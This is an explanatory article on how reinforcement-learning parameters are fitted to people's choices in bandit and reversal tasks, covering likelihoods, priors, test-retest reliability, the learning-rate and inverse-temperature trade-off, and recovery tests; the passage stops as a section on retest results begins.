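# How stable are the reinforcement-learning parameters fitted to a person's choices?

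## How learning parameters are fitted to a person's choices

Reinforcement-learning models describe how a person learns from reward by trial and error. The person picks an option, sees the reward, updates their estimate of the option's value, and picks again. The model describes this process with two equations that contain a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. Researchers choose the parameter values separately for each person so that the equations match that person's choices as closely as possible. One parameter represents how fast the person learns, and another represents how consistently they act on what they have learned.

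The learning equation comes from a theory of Pavlovian conditioning that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. It became popular in neuroscience partly because activity in the brain's dopamine system tracks one of its terms, the difference between the reward someone got and the reward they expected. Researchers now correlate fitted parameters with age and psychiatric symptoms, compare them between patients and healthy volunteers, and use them to measure a drug's effects. Much of this work treats the parameters as characteristics of a person that last beyond the experiment. Researchers can test this by having the same person play the same game a month later, or a different game, and checking whether the fitted parameters are similar.

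Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain why researchers fit a model to choices in a learning task instead of simply counting correct answers. Each trial depends on everything that happened before it, so every trial is unique and averaging across trials works less well than it does elsewhere in psychology.

### The tasks as a participant meets them

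In the simplest bandit task, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", the participant chooses between two options with fixed odds and has to learn which one pays better. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, ran a version online. The participant sees two pictures of everyday objects, such as a bell and a clock, and picks one. In some blocks a pick wins a dollar or nothing; in others it loses a dollar or nothing. The better picture gives the better result 80% of the time for some pairs and 70% for others, so the feedback is often misleading, even for a perfect player. Each pair appears 20 times, for a total of 160 trials, and each dollar on the screen is worth five cents of real bonus.

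In a restless bandit task, the odds change over time, so an option that was poor earlier may now be the best. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, used a version with four boxes and 200 trials, which takes about 15 minutes. Opening a box reveals a green token (a win), a red token (a loss), both, or neither. Each box has its own chances of a win and a loss, which change independently. The participant has to keep deciding whether to stay with a box that has often produced wins or check the others.

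A reversal learning task has two options, and the better one becomes the worse one without warning. Schaaf and colleagues showed their participants a circle and a square, each of which could win or lose a dollar. The circle might win 80% of the time and the square 20% for a number of trials, and then the odds would swap. At times both shapes won 50% of the time. The odds changed once the participant had chosen the better shape on 7 of the last 10 trials, or after 16 trials at the latest, and the game stopped at 250 trials. Participants knew that switches would happen, but not when. Because a quick learner triggers more reversals than a slow one, two people doing this task don't get quite the same experience.

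### The two equations

The model holds an estimated value, Q, for each option. After a choice that pays reward r, the value of the chosen option changes:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the old estimate. At α = 1, the new estimate equals the last outcome. At lower settings, it is an average of past outcomes in which older ones count less. With α = 0.3, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.30, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that about 0.15.

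A choice rule then turns values into probabilities. With two options, the chance of picking option 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q1 − Q2)))

where β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly a difference in value steers the choice. (Schaaf and colleagues write it τ.) At β = 0 the person picks at random however large the difference; as β grows, the person almost always takes the option with the higher value. For more than two options, such as the four boxes, the rule generalises to the softmax: the probability of each option is exp(βQ) for that option, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all of them.

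For example, if α = 0.3, β = 3 and both values start at 0, the chance of choosing either option is 0.50. The participant picks option 1 and receives a reward of 1. The prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, so Q1 rises by 0.3 × 1, to 0.3. The chance of choosing option 1 again is then 1/(1 + exp(−3 × 0.3)) = 0.71. With β = 10, it would be 0.95.

A strong reaction to one win could come from a high learning rate or from a high β, which makes choices follow value closely. When Wilson and Collins simulated the model across many settings, each parameter affected both how fast the model learned early on and how well it performed later, and the learning rate that earned the most reward depended on β. Parameters that have similar effects on choices, as these do, are a common problem in fitting.

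Many studies use separate learning rates for gains and losses, because people may revise their expectations more after good news than after bad. Schaaf and colleagues found that models with two learning rates fitted better than models with one in both of their tasks. They also used the fits from their first session to simulate players of the bandit task, whose learning rates averaged 0.70 for gains and 0.25 for losses. At those rates, a gain moves a player's expectation 70% of the way to the outcome, and a loss moves it 25% of the way.

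Mkrtchian and colleagues' best-fitting model has five parameters: a learning rate and a sensitivity for rewards, a learning rate and a sensitivity for punishments, and a "lapse" parameter for choices made at random. Reward sensitivity multiplies the size of the reward. In a simple model it has the same effect as the inverse temperature, β. If values start at zero, doubling reward sensitivity doubles every Q, and therefore every difference between Qs, so the choice probabilities are the same as if β had doubled.

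### From a sequence of choices to a likelihood

Researchers cannot observe α or β directly. They have a list of choices and outcomes, and for any pair of parameter values they can calculate the likelihood, which is the probability of that list under the model.

The likelihood of a person's choices is calculated trial by trial. Before each trial, the previous choices and rewards determine the current value of each option, and these values determine the probability of choosing each one. The researcher records the probability of the option the person chose, then updates the values using the outcome the person received. The product of the recorded probabilities is the likelihood of the whole sequence of choices.

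Suppose a participant picks the left option and wins, picks left again and gets nothing, then switches to the right. Under α = 0.3 and β = 3, the first choice has probability 0.50 and the second 0.71. The miss lowers the left option's value from 0.30 to 0.21, so the switch has probability 0.35. The product of the three probabilities is about 0.12. Under α = 0.8 with the same β, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.92 and 0.38, and their product is about 0.18. The higher learning rate fits better because the participant stayed after a win and switched after a miss, as someone who gives the latest outcome a lot of weight would do.

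In a real session, multiplying the probabilities of all the choices gives a very small number. If each of 1,000 choices has a probability of one half, the likelihood is about 10 to the power −301, close to the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. Software therefore adds up the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The best parameters are the same, because the logarithm rises whenever the likelihood does.

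### Maximum likelihood, priors and hierarchical models

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter values with the highest likelihood. An optimiser starts from a guess and adjusts the values until it can no longer improve the likelihood. It may stop at a local maximum, so researchers restart it from many places and keep the best result. Schaaf and colleagues used 20 random starts per participant, with learning rates confined to the range 0 to 1 and inverse temperatures to 0 to 20. The method uses only the person's own choices, so it gives poor estimates when there is little data. For the three-choice sequence above, it gives a learning rate of exactly 1 and an inverse temperature at whatever ceiling the researcher has set, and three choices are too few to justify either value. A session of 160 or 250 trials is far more informative, but estimates can still end up at a limit, which Wilson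 and Collins treat as often, though not always, a sign of a problem.

A prior is a distribution over parameter values, set before seeing this person's choices, that gives more weight to values known to be common among people in general. Maximum a posteriori estimation multiplies the prior by the likelihood and takes the peak of the result. With a completely flat prior, this is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. In the three-choice example, the learning rate of 0.8 had a likelihood 42% higher than the learning rate of 0.3. A mild prior proportional to α(1 − α), which peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, shrinks that advantage to 8% and rules out a learning rate of exactly 1. Three choices hardly justify more confidence than that. However, a bad prior introduces its own error by pulling the estimates for an unusual person towards ordinary values.

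A hierarchical model estimates the prior and everyone's parameters together. It treats each person's parameters as draws from a group distribution whose mean and spread are also unknown. This pulls each estimate towards the group's average, most strongly where the person's own choices are least informative, an effect known as shrinkage. Researchers usually fit these models with a sampling method that gives a range of plausible values for each person instead of a single number. Shrinkage tends to make individual estimates more accurate, but it also makes people look more alike, which complicates comparisons between them. When the same people returned for another session, Mkrtchian and colleagues gave each session its own group distribution in their main analysis, because a shared one could have artificially inflated the agreement between sessions. Joint models, which deliberately link the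 sessions, are a separate approach.

### Measuring agreement between two sessions

The Pearson correlation, r, is one way to measure how well people's learning rates from two sessions agree. It measures how closely the pairs of values lie along a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 to 1 (a perfect rising line). Its weakness here is that points on any rising line give an r of 1, even if the learning rates changed between sessions. If three people have learning rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in one session and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the next, r is 1 although everyone's learning rate has halved.

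The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is stricter. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For test-retest work the variance of interest is the variance between people:

ICC = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

If learning rates have a variance of 0.02 between people and 0.03 within a person from one session to the next, the ICC is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40. One person's two estimates would typically differ by about 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

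That formula is the consistency form, which ignores any shift that everybody shares. The absolute-agreement form adds the variance between sessions to the denominator, so a shared shift lowers the result. If differences between the session averages add a variance of 0.01, agreement drops to 0.02/0.06 = 0.33, while consistency stays at 0.40. For the three people whose learning rates halved, consistency is 0.80 but agreement is only 0.46.

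Methodologists disagree about which form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to report. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, recommend absolute agreement for every test-retest study. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both agreement and consistency whenever there is a systematic shift, because the difference between the two reveals it. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus in the measurement literature. The labels can also mislead, since Schaaf and colleagues describe their ICC(3,1) as a measure of agreement, whereas Koo and Li list ICC(3,1) as a measure of consistency. Schaaf and colleagues' published variance shares include a separate share for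 the session, as an agreement measure should. That share is close to zero for most of their parameters, so the label makes little difference.

An ICC also depends on who is in the sample. If the within-person variance stays at 0.03 but a more varied group has a between-person variance of 0.06, the ICC rises from 0.40 to 0.67, although the measurement has not improved.

Papers usually translate the number into a word, and they draw the lines in different places:

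| ICC | Koo and Li | Mkrtchian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.40 | poor | poor |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | poor | fair |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | moderate | fair |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | moderate | good |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | good | excellent |
| above 0.90 | excellent | excellent |

The reliability of 0.40 in the worked example is therefore "poor" in one paper and "fair" in another, so a report of "good reliability" means little without the number. Koo and Li say that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist, and that their labels should be applied to the confidence interval rather than the single estimate. With samples of about 50 to 70 people, which are common in this field, the interval can easily span two or three labels.

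Low reliability weakens the correlation a study can observe between a parameter and any other measure. If learning rate and symptom severity truly correlated at 0.5, and learning rate were measured with a reliability of 0.40, the observed correlation would be only about 0.32, even if the symptom questionnaire had no measurement error.

### What "a person's learning rate" takes for granted

People who talk about someone's learning rate usually mean several things at once, and each needs its own evidence.

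A fitted parameter is well measured when the estimate lies close to the value that governed the person's choices in that session. Too few trials or very noisy choices can make the estimate inaccurate. Researchers can test for this with simulations, because they set the true value themselves. But Wilson and Collins call success in such a test a best-case scenario, since whatever produces human choices is likely more complicated than any model. A parameter can also fit well and still belong to the wrong model. In an example Wilson and Collins retell, a model that only repeats earlier choices and ignores reward fits data from a reversal task better than a model that responds to reward, yet it can't reverse at all when run by itself.

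They also mean that the same person doing the same task next month would get roughly the same value. A retest study gives some evidence about this, but its ICC does not separate change in the person from measurement error. In the example, the ICC would be 0.40 whether the within-person variance of 0.03 was pure noise around a constant learning rate or came from exact measurements of people who had changed.

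Stability can also mean that a learning rate holds across tasks, so that a fast learner in the bandit task is also a fast learner in the reversal task. There is reason to doubt this even before collecting data, because the best learning rate depends on the task. A low rate works better in the long run when the odds are fixed, because it averages out bad luck, but a high rate catches up sooner when the odds flip. A sensible person might well use different rates. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* (2013), an essay on interpreting fitted parameters, describes an estimation task that let researchers compute learning rates directly from individual trials, without fitting a model, and the rates clearly depended on the task. A high retest ICC on a single task can't show that a learning rate holds across tasks, because everything peculiar to that task is present in both sessions.

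Computational psychiatrists hope to use these parameters to diagnose patients and choose treatments. For that, an estimate would need to be accurate on the day of testing, still correct when treatment starts, and informative about life outside the game. An AI assistant that infers what someone values from choices made while they are still learning would need the same. A person who picks the worse option may like it, may not yet have found out about the better one, or may have slipped. The assistant can weigh these explanations only if it knows how fast the person learns and how noisily they choose.

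## Parameter trade-offs and the recovery test

A fitting program returns one best value for the learning rate, α, and one for the inverse temperature, β, but other pairs of values may fit the same choices almost as well. This happens because of the model's equations, in which a higher learning rate combined with a lower inverse temperature often predicts nearly the same behaviour. Researchers therefore test their fitting procedure on simulated people, whose true parameters they know, before trusting its estimates for real people.

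### The ridge between learning rate and inverse temperature

The learner in the earlier example had α = 0.3 and β = 3, and the first reward raised Q1 from 0 to 0.3. The log-odds of choosing option 1 again (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of repeating and the chance of switching) equal β(Q1 − Q2), or 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. When both values start at 0, the log-odds after one reward are always αβ. A second learner with α = 0.6 and β = 1.5, who learns twice as fast and follows value half as closely, therefore also has log-odds of 0.9. Both repeat with probability 0.71, so they can't be distinguished by their choices at this point, however many are observed.

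A second reward on the same option separates the two learners a little. Q1 rises to 0.51 for the first learner and 0.84 for the second. Multiplying by β gives log-odds of 1.53 and 1.26, or repeat probabilities of 0.82 and 0.78. A difference this small is hard to detect in yes-or-no data. If the first learner is the real one, it takes an average of about 530 choices made at exactly this point before the evidence favours the correct setting by 20 to 1. After three rewards in a row, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.80, and about 150 choices would be enough.

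Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, rewrite the learning equation in a way that makes the reason easy to see. They treat β as a multiplier on reward, which in the simple model comes to the same thing. The latest reward then enters the option's value with weight αβ, and that weight shrinks by a factor of (1 − α) with each further update. For the two learners above, the weights are:

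| Reward | α = 0.3, β = 3 | α = 0.6, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| latest | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| one before | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| two before | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| three before | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The learners react identically to the latest outcome and differ only in how long older outcomes influence their choices. In the standard model, an option's value changes only when the person picks it, so the influence of older outcomes fades with each pick of that option rather than with each trial. Zhu and colleagues use a variant in which the values of unchosen options fade too. People's choices provide a lot of evidence about the first row of the table but much less about the other rows, because older rewards have less influence and newer ones partly obscure it.

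Pairs of α and β with the same product αβ lie along a curve, and the likelihood forms a ridge that roughly follows it. The likelihood falls steeply on either side of the ridge, because changing the product changes the reaction to the latest outcome, but it is nearly level along the top. Reversing a handful of choices can therefore move the maximum far along the ridge, raising the estimate of α and lowering that of β, or the reverse.

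The top of the ridge is flattest when learning is slow. For small α, each reward adds close to αβ to the log-odds, so the data provide little information about the two parameters beyond their product. For example, α = 0.02 with β = 45 and α = 0.04 with β = 22.5 have the same product, and even after five straight rewards they predict repeat probabilities of 98.7% and 98.5%.

A better optimiser doesn't fix this. Zhu and colleagues show that the fitting problem is not convex, so a search can stop at a local maximum. They first solve an easier, convex problem in which the weights on past rewards only have to decline, rather than shrink by a constant factor. Their method performs about as well as the best existing ones in much less computing time. But when many parameter values fit almost equally well, slightly different choices would still have moved the best fit, however quickly the method finds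 it.

### Reporting the product, or fixing one of the two

Some researchers accept that they can measure only the product of the learning rate and the inverse temperature, and report that. Hitchcock, Radulescu and colleagues did this in *Assessing the Potential of Computational Modeling in Clinical Science*, for a bandit task whose options differ on several features, only one of which matters for reward. They analysed the product as a single parameter because they had found that the two parameters were highly correlated in the same data.

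The product of α and β is sensible to report if the question is how strongly people react to the latest outcome, but it doesn't show how often they eventually choose the better option. If one option always pays, a learner with α = 0.3 and β = 3 eventually picks it 95% of the time, while a learner with α = 0.6 and β = 1.5 picks it only 82% of the time, although both have a product of 0.9.

Another solution is to fix one parameter for everybody. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) fixes β at 25 in all its models because β trades off with the learning rate, and describes this as common practice. Its models have a separate parameter for random errors, which can account for some of the noise that β would otherwise represent. However, real differences in β may still show up as differences in other parameters. If a person's true values are α = 0.3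 and β = 3, a simple model with β fixed at 25 needs a learning rate of 0.036 to match that person's reaction to a first reward, so someone who chooses noisily will appear to learn slowly.

*Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* fixes the learning rate at 0.06 instead. The experiment's deterministic outcomes made the learning rate and the choice parameter so strongly anti-correlated that the models couldn't estimate them independently. The researchers repeated their model comparison with six learning rates between 0.01 and 0.20 to check whether the value mattered. Simulation tests recovered every remaining parameter with a correlation above 0.99, but with the learning rate, the hardest parameter to estimate, already fixed by assumption.

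A study's conclusions about an illness may depend on whether it can separate the two parameters. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) asked whether people with anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, respond less to reward itself or learn less from it. In the model, lower reward sensitivity makes an option's value settle at a lower level, while a lower learning rate makes it settle more slowly. In their simulations, each change roughly reproduced the same weakened preference for the more rewarded response. They concluded that the two parameters can partly substitute for each other and that separating them would require a lot of data, so they pooled 392 sessions from six experiments.

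Even then, the fitted reward sensitivities and learning rates correlated at −0.41, and Huys and colleagues attribute at least part of that to the trade-off. A reader who didn't know about the ridge might conclude that people who care more about reward learn more slowly. Anhedonia was associated with lower reward sensitivity but showed no significant link to learning rate. To check that the fitting hadn't produced this pattern, Huys and colleagues generated 70 artificial copies of the whole dataset from the fitted model and analysed each one. The link with reward sensitivity tended to persist (median p = 0.04), and no link with learning rate appeared (median p = 0.71). This is decent evidence that the two parameters can be distinguished across hundreds of sessions, but it gives little reason to think that one person's session would be enough.

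The same difficulty arises in other cognitive models. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that strong correlations between parameters are likely wherever a model combines a subjective value function with a noisy choice rule. They show such correlations in models of risky choice, categorisation and memory, and find in simulations that the correlations make it harder to detect group differences or links with outside measures. Making the error term constant was one change that helped. Hunt (2020) found a similar problem in learning models, where different parameter combinations plausibly produced overlapping sequences of choices in short, simple tasks. Recovery improved when Hunt replaced the softmax with an epsilon-greedy rule, which takes the best option except on a fixed fraction of trials,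 when it picks at random. Under that rule the amount of noise does not depend on the size of the value difference, which probably explains the improvement. However, people may not choose that way, and parameters from the wrong choice rule are of little use even if they are easy to recover.

### The scale of value

More data gradually makes the learning rate α and the inverse temperature β easier to tell apart, because they affect choices differently over a long enough sequence. But in the simple model, no amount of data can separate reward sensitivity from β.

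van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, set out the problem by adding reward sensitivity to the learning rule as a multiplier, γ:

Q ← Q + α(γr − Q)

If the values start at zero, γ multiplies every Q, so the choices depend on β and γ only through βγ. Someone with β = 3 and γ = 1 has exactly the same choice probabilities as someone with β = 1.5 and γ = 2, on every trial and after every possible history. (van Maanen and Miletić write the measurable quantity as the ratio β/γ, but their own learning rule implies the product.)

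Researchers normally avoid this problem by setting γ to 1, often without mentioning it. This assumes that a dollar, or 100 points, matters equally to every participant. That is a strong assumption in a study of depression, for example, where the interesting possibility is that the reward matters more to some participants than to others. If β correlates with symptoms when γ is fixed at 1, γ would correlate with them just as well if the researcher had fixed β instead. Without other evidence or a further assumption, researchers can't distinguish a person who cares a great deal about the money but chooses carelessly from one who cares little but chooses carefully.

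β also has units. If an analyst codes a win as 1 and obtains β = 3, coding the same win as 100 points gives β = 0.03, with identical predictions. Two papers' inverse temperatures are therefore comparable only if the papers scaled their rewards in the same way. Some relative quantities escape the problem: when a model has one sensitivity for gains and another for losses, a common multiplier cancels out of their ratio, so choices can show that a person weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. The learning rate escapes too. As van Maanen and Miletić point out, it keeps the same value whichever of β and γ the researcher fixes.

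### How a recovery test works

Parameter recovery measures how much the trade-offs reduce the accuracy of the fitted parameters in a particular experiment. The researcher simulates choices on the task using known parameter values, fits the model to those choices, and compares the fitted values with the true ones.

The first decision is which parameters to give the simulated participants. Wilson and Collins recommend matching the range of values fitted to the real participants if those fits exist, or the range in earlier studies if the model has been published before. They suggest simulating as wide a range as possible only for a completely new model. Poor recovery at extreme values matters little if no real participant has them. But testing only the range where recovery works would be cheating if the real estimates fall outside it.

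Next, each invented person plays the task. On every trial, the program calculates the probability of choosing each option and draws a random number between 0 and 1 to make the choice. If the chance of choosing option 1 is 0.71, any number below 0.71 selects it. The program then draws a win or a loss from the odds of the chosen option and updates the value. The simulated task has to match the real one closely. If participants had 160 trials, the simulated people should get 160, and if the odds in a reversal task flip after 7 good choices out of 10, the flips in the simulation must depend on the simulated choices. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, describe a single routine that runs the task for human participants, generates artificial data and calculates the likelihood, which makes mismatches less likely.

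The researcher then fits the simulated choices with the same program, starting points, limits and priors that the real data will get, and plots the recovered values against the true ones. A correlation coefficient summarises the plot but can hide problems. Recovery may be good over half the range and very poor over the other half, or every estimate may be too low by the same amount, which does not change the correlation. In Wilson and Collins's experience, a weak correlation or biased estimates are fairly likely to mean a bug in the code. If there is no bug, the experiment probably has too little data for the model.

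Finally, the researcher correlates the recovered parameters with each other. Suppose the simulation drew the learning rate α and the inverse temperature β independently. If the recovered values still correlate negatively, the fitting produced the correlation by moving the estimates along the ridge. Wilson and Collins say that redesigning the experiment or rewriting the model sometimes removes such a trade-off. When it can't be avoided, they say researchers should report it so that nobody over-interprets a similar correlation in real data.

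In their example, Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 people, each playing a two-option bandit with payoff probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for 1,000 trials. They drew learning rates (α) evenly between 0 and 1. True and fitted values agreed fairly well overall, but β was recovered best between about 1 and 10, and the worst errors in α tended to occur when β was outside that range. Near β = 0, choices are close to random and contain almost no information about learning. When β is high, a person who has learned the true payoff probabilities, which differ by 0.6, rarely picks the worse option. They do so about 2.5 times in 1,000 trials with β = 10 and almost never with β = 20, so only a few choices distinguish a β of 10 from any larger value.

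### The range of simulated people flatters the correlation

A recovery correlation depends on how much the simulated people differ, just as an ICC depends on who is in the sample. The simulation design in *Learning environment-specific learning rates* shows how this happens. For each learning environment, the researchers simulated 64 groups of 36 people, with two blocks of 120 trials per person, as in their experiment. The groups' average learning rates were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and individuals within a group varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, the spread the researchers had observed in real participants. They then pooled all 2,304 simulated people and correlated true with estimated values.

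Suppose each estimated learning rate differs from the true rate by a random error with a variance of 0.03. If the true rates within one group have a variance of 0.04, the recovery correlation is the square root of 0.04/0.07, or 0.76. Pooling the groups adds a variance of 0.05 from the differences between their averages. The correlation then rises to the square root of 0.09/0.12, or 0.87, although no individual estimate has become more accurate. The pooled correlation is a fair measure of whether the procedure works across many kinds of group, but the within-group correlation is the relevant one for telling apart the 36 people who took part.

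*Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* takes the narrower approach. It simulated 100 datasets for each of 28 participants, drawing parameters from a normal distribution based on the mean and spread of the participants' estimates. Most parameters recovered well, but one inverse temperature recovered poorly in the main model, and two parameters recovered relatively weakly in a competing model. Such results look less impressive but are more useful. Even this design can somewhat overstate recovery, because the spread of fitted values includes estimation error as well as real differences between people, unless a prior or a hierarchical model has pulled the estimates together.

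### Trial numbers, task design and response times

More trials help, but some parameters need far more than others. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* tests this directly. In the two-stage task, a first choice leads, with some uncertainty, to one of two further choices, and only the second choice earns a reward. A planning weight describes how far the person uses knowledge of which first choice leads where. The correlations between true and recovered values, when the model used choices alone, were:

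| Parameter | 200 trials | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage learning rate | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Second-stage learning rate | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Planning weight | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| First-stage inverse temperature | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Second-stage inverse temperature | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The two learning rates come from the same people and the same session, yet recovery is nearly perfect for one after 200 trials and still mediocre for the other after 1,000. "Learning rates recover well" therefore means almost nothing without the task and the trial count. Running 5,000 trials is not a realistic remedy, because it would take more than six hours even at the pace of the four-box task that Mkrtchian and colleagues used.

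Hitchcock and colleagues found a similar pattern in real players by comparing the first and second halves of one session. The parameter for how fast the weights of unchosen options decay had an ICC of only 0.35 to 0.38 with 10 to 12 games from each half, and 0.68 with all of the roughly 23. The ICC for the product of learning rate and inverse temperature rose much less with extra games, so session length was evidently not the only thing limiting its reliability.

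The workable range of the inverse temperature, β, also varies between tasks. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, a study of learning from wins and losses, simulated a single task block with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.99 and β from 1 to 36. All the parameters were recovered well except when β was very low. The average β in the study was 18, a value that would be recovered badly in Wilson and Collins' example. The two results are compatible because the effect of a given β on choices depends on how far apart the options' values are. A task that keeps the values close together leaves room for errors even when β is high.

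Recovery also depends on the model. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, which uses a reversal learning task, reports that models with fewer parameters were generally easier to recover, and that separate learning rates for wins and losses might particularly harm recovery. But Schaaf and colleagues found that models with two learning rates fitted their participants better. In the reversal-learning simulations, models with reward sensitivities also did better than models with inverse temperatures. The two versions of the simplest model produce identical choices, so any advantage must come from the more complex models or from how priors act on the parameters.

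Recording how long each choice takes also provides more information from a session. A drift-diffusion model treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold, so a slow response suggests the options seemed close in value. In the two-stage task study, adding response times in this way raised recovery of the planning weight after 200 trials from 0.61 to 0.90, better than choices alone achieved after 1,000. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* also reports better recovery from a joint model of choices and response times than from a choice-only model, even though the joint model has more parameters. Preferring fewer parameters is therefore a decent rule of thumb as long as the amount of information per trial stays the same.

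### Estimation with neural networks

Several groups have tried replacing the usual search for the highest likelihood with a neural network. In one common version, the researcher simulates many artificial people with known parameters and trains the network to predict those parameters from the sequence of choices and rewards. The trained network then estimates a real participant's parameters from their sequence. This method does not require calculating a likelihood, which helps with models whose likelihood is difficult or impossible to write down.

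This gives better estimates for ordinary learning models in some comparisons but not others. *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation* compares a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, with the standard maximum a posteriori fit on a four-parameter learning model. The recovery correlations for the network and the standard fit were almost identical: 0.91 and 0.90 for β, 0.89 and 0.88 for the loss learning rate, 0.79 and 0.78 for the tendency to repeat choices, and 0.52 and 0.53 for the gain learning rate. Since two such different methods recovered the gain learning rate about equally poorly, the most likely explanation is that the choices contain little information about it.

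In *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models*, Xiong, Li and colleagues compared a neural network with Nelder–Mead, a widely used search method, on ten datasets from humans and animals performing bandit tasks. The two methods predicted the choices almost equally well but gave substantially different parameters, which Xiong and colleagues call parameter ambiguity. This is what one would expect if the methods had found different points on a ridge of parameter values that fit the choices about equally well. A study could then report different learning rates for the same participants just because it used a different optimiser.

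Because predictive accuracy didn't distinguish between the estimates, Xiong and colleagues compared other properties. According to an earlier abstract of *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models*, the network's parameters lost less accuracy than Nelder–Mead's on data not used for fitting and were more robust to perturbation. They were also closer to the true values in simulations with limited data and more consistent across repeated measurements of the same subject.

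The network's advantage may be mostly the kind that a prior provides, which would explain how these findings fit together. Priors help most when data are scarce, and the network came closer to the true values in simulations with limited data. In *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation*, the standard method that matched the network used priors, and it had beaten maximum likelihood in the same study. Comparing Xiong and colleagues' network with a good hierarchical model would test this interpretation better than comparing it with Nelder–Mead.

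A network trained on simulations also depends on their assumptions. *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models*, which studies choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, finds that deep learning eases some recovery problems but that a poor training set can create new ones. If the simulated people differ from the real ones, the network may give confident estimates based on slightly wrong assumptions.

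### Real people do not follow the model

The simulated choices in a recovery test follow the fitted equations exactly, so even a perfect correlation between the original and recovered parameters can't show that real people learn this way.

Suppose a participant tends to repeat their last choice out of habit, whatever the outcome. If the model has no term for habit, the repetition will be attributed to its other parameters. The fitted learning rate may come out too low, for example, because a low rate lets an option keep most of its value after a miss, which makes picking it again look reasonable. The recovery test may still be flawless, because the simulated people are generated from the same model and have no habits. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* reports that learning models fitted to simulated data passed many standard checks of fit despite leaving something out, and still gave biased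 estimates of the parameters they did include. Researchers can look for such biases by simulating people from a richer model and fitting the simpler one, but only for omissions they have thought of.

Simulated people also don't press the wrong key by accident. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 lowers the log-likelihood by about as much as 135 choices with a probability of 0.95, so a single slip can noticeably lower the estimated β of someone who otherwise chooses very consistently. Guo (2025) notes that such outliers can bias likelihood-based estimates, and compares the likelihood with three less sensitive measures of fit on simulated data with varying amounts of contamination. This recovery test is more demanding than the usual one, and arguably more realistic for experiments that people do at home in a browser.

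The standard simulation also keeps α and β constant throughout the session, so it leaves out people whose parameters change. Participants may sample widely at first and settle down later, or realize halfway through that the odds can flip. If someone's learning rate is 0.2 for half the session and 0.6 for the rest, the fit will usually give a compromise that describes neither half.

Some newer methods are designed to track parameters as they change. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* trains a network on simulated people whose parameters vary over time. On 30 new simulated people, the network estimated β more accurately than either a fixed-parameter model or a Bayesian alternative. Its advantage for the learning rate was not statistically significant.

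Xiong, Li and colleagues, in *DynamicRL*, use neural networks trained on real choices to estimate the parameters on every trial. Across eight datasets, their method predicted held-out choices better than models with fixed parameters. In one task, where people make four dictated choices and then one or six free ones, the learning rate fell over the free trials while β and the tendency to repeat choices rose. In some tasks, a parameter varied more between blocks within a person than between people.

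That last result is a serious warning for anyone who wants one number per person, but some of the apparent movement in α and β could be the old trade-off between them, now happening from trial to trial. Xiong and colleagues prevented the repetition parameter from responding to rewards, so that it couldn't absorb the effects of α and β. They didn't use a similar constraint to separate α from β, which the same network produces from the same inputs.

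A recovery test also cannot detect change between sessions. A test based on January's data gives the same correlation whether or not the participant learns differently in February. Simulation can help with this only if the researcher simulates both sessions, keeps each person's parameters constant across them, and measures how well the two sets of estimates agree. This agreement, the simulated ceiling, is lower than the recovery correlation because both sets of estimates contain errors.

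## Repeating the same task weeks later

Schaaf and colleagues gave people the bandit task or the reversal task twice, five weeks apart. For each parameter, the agreement between sessions can be compared with a simulated ceiling, which is how well the sessions could have agreed if nobody's parameters had changed.

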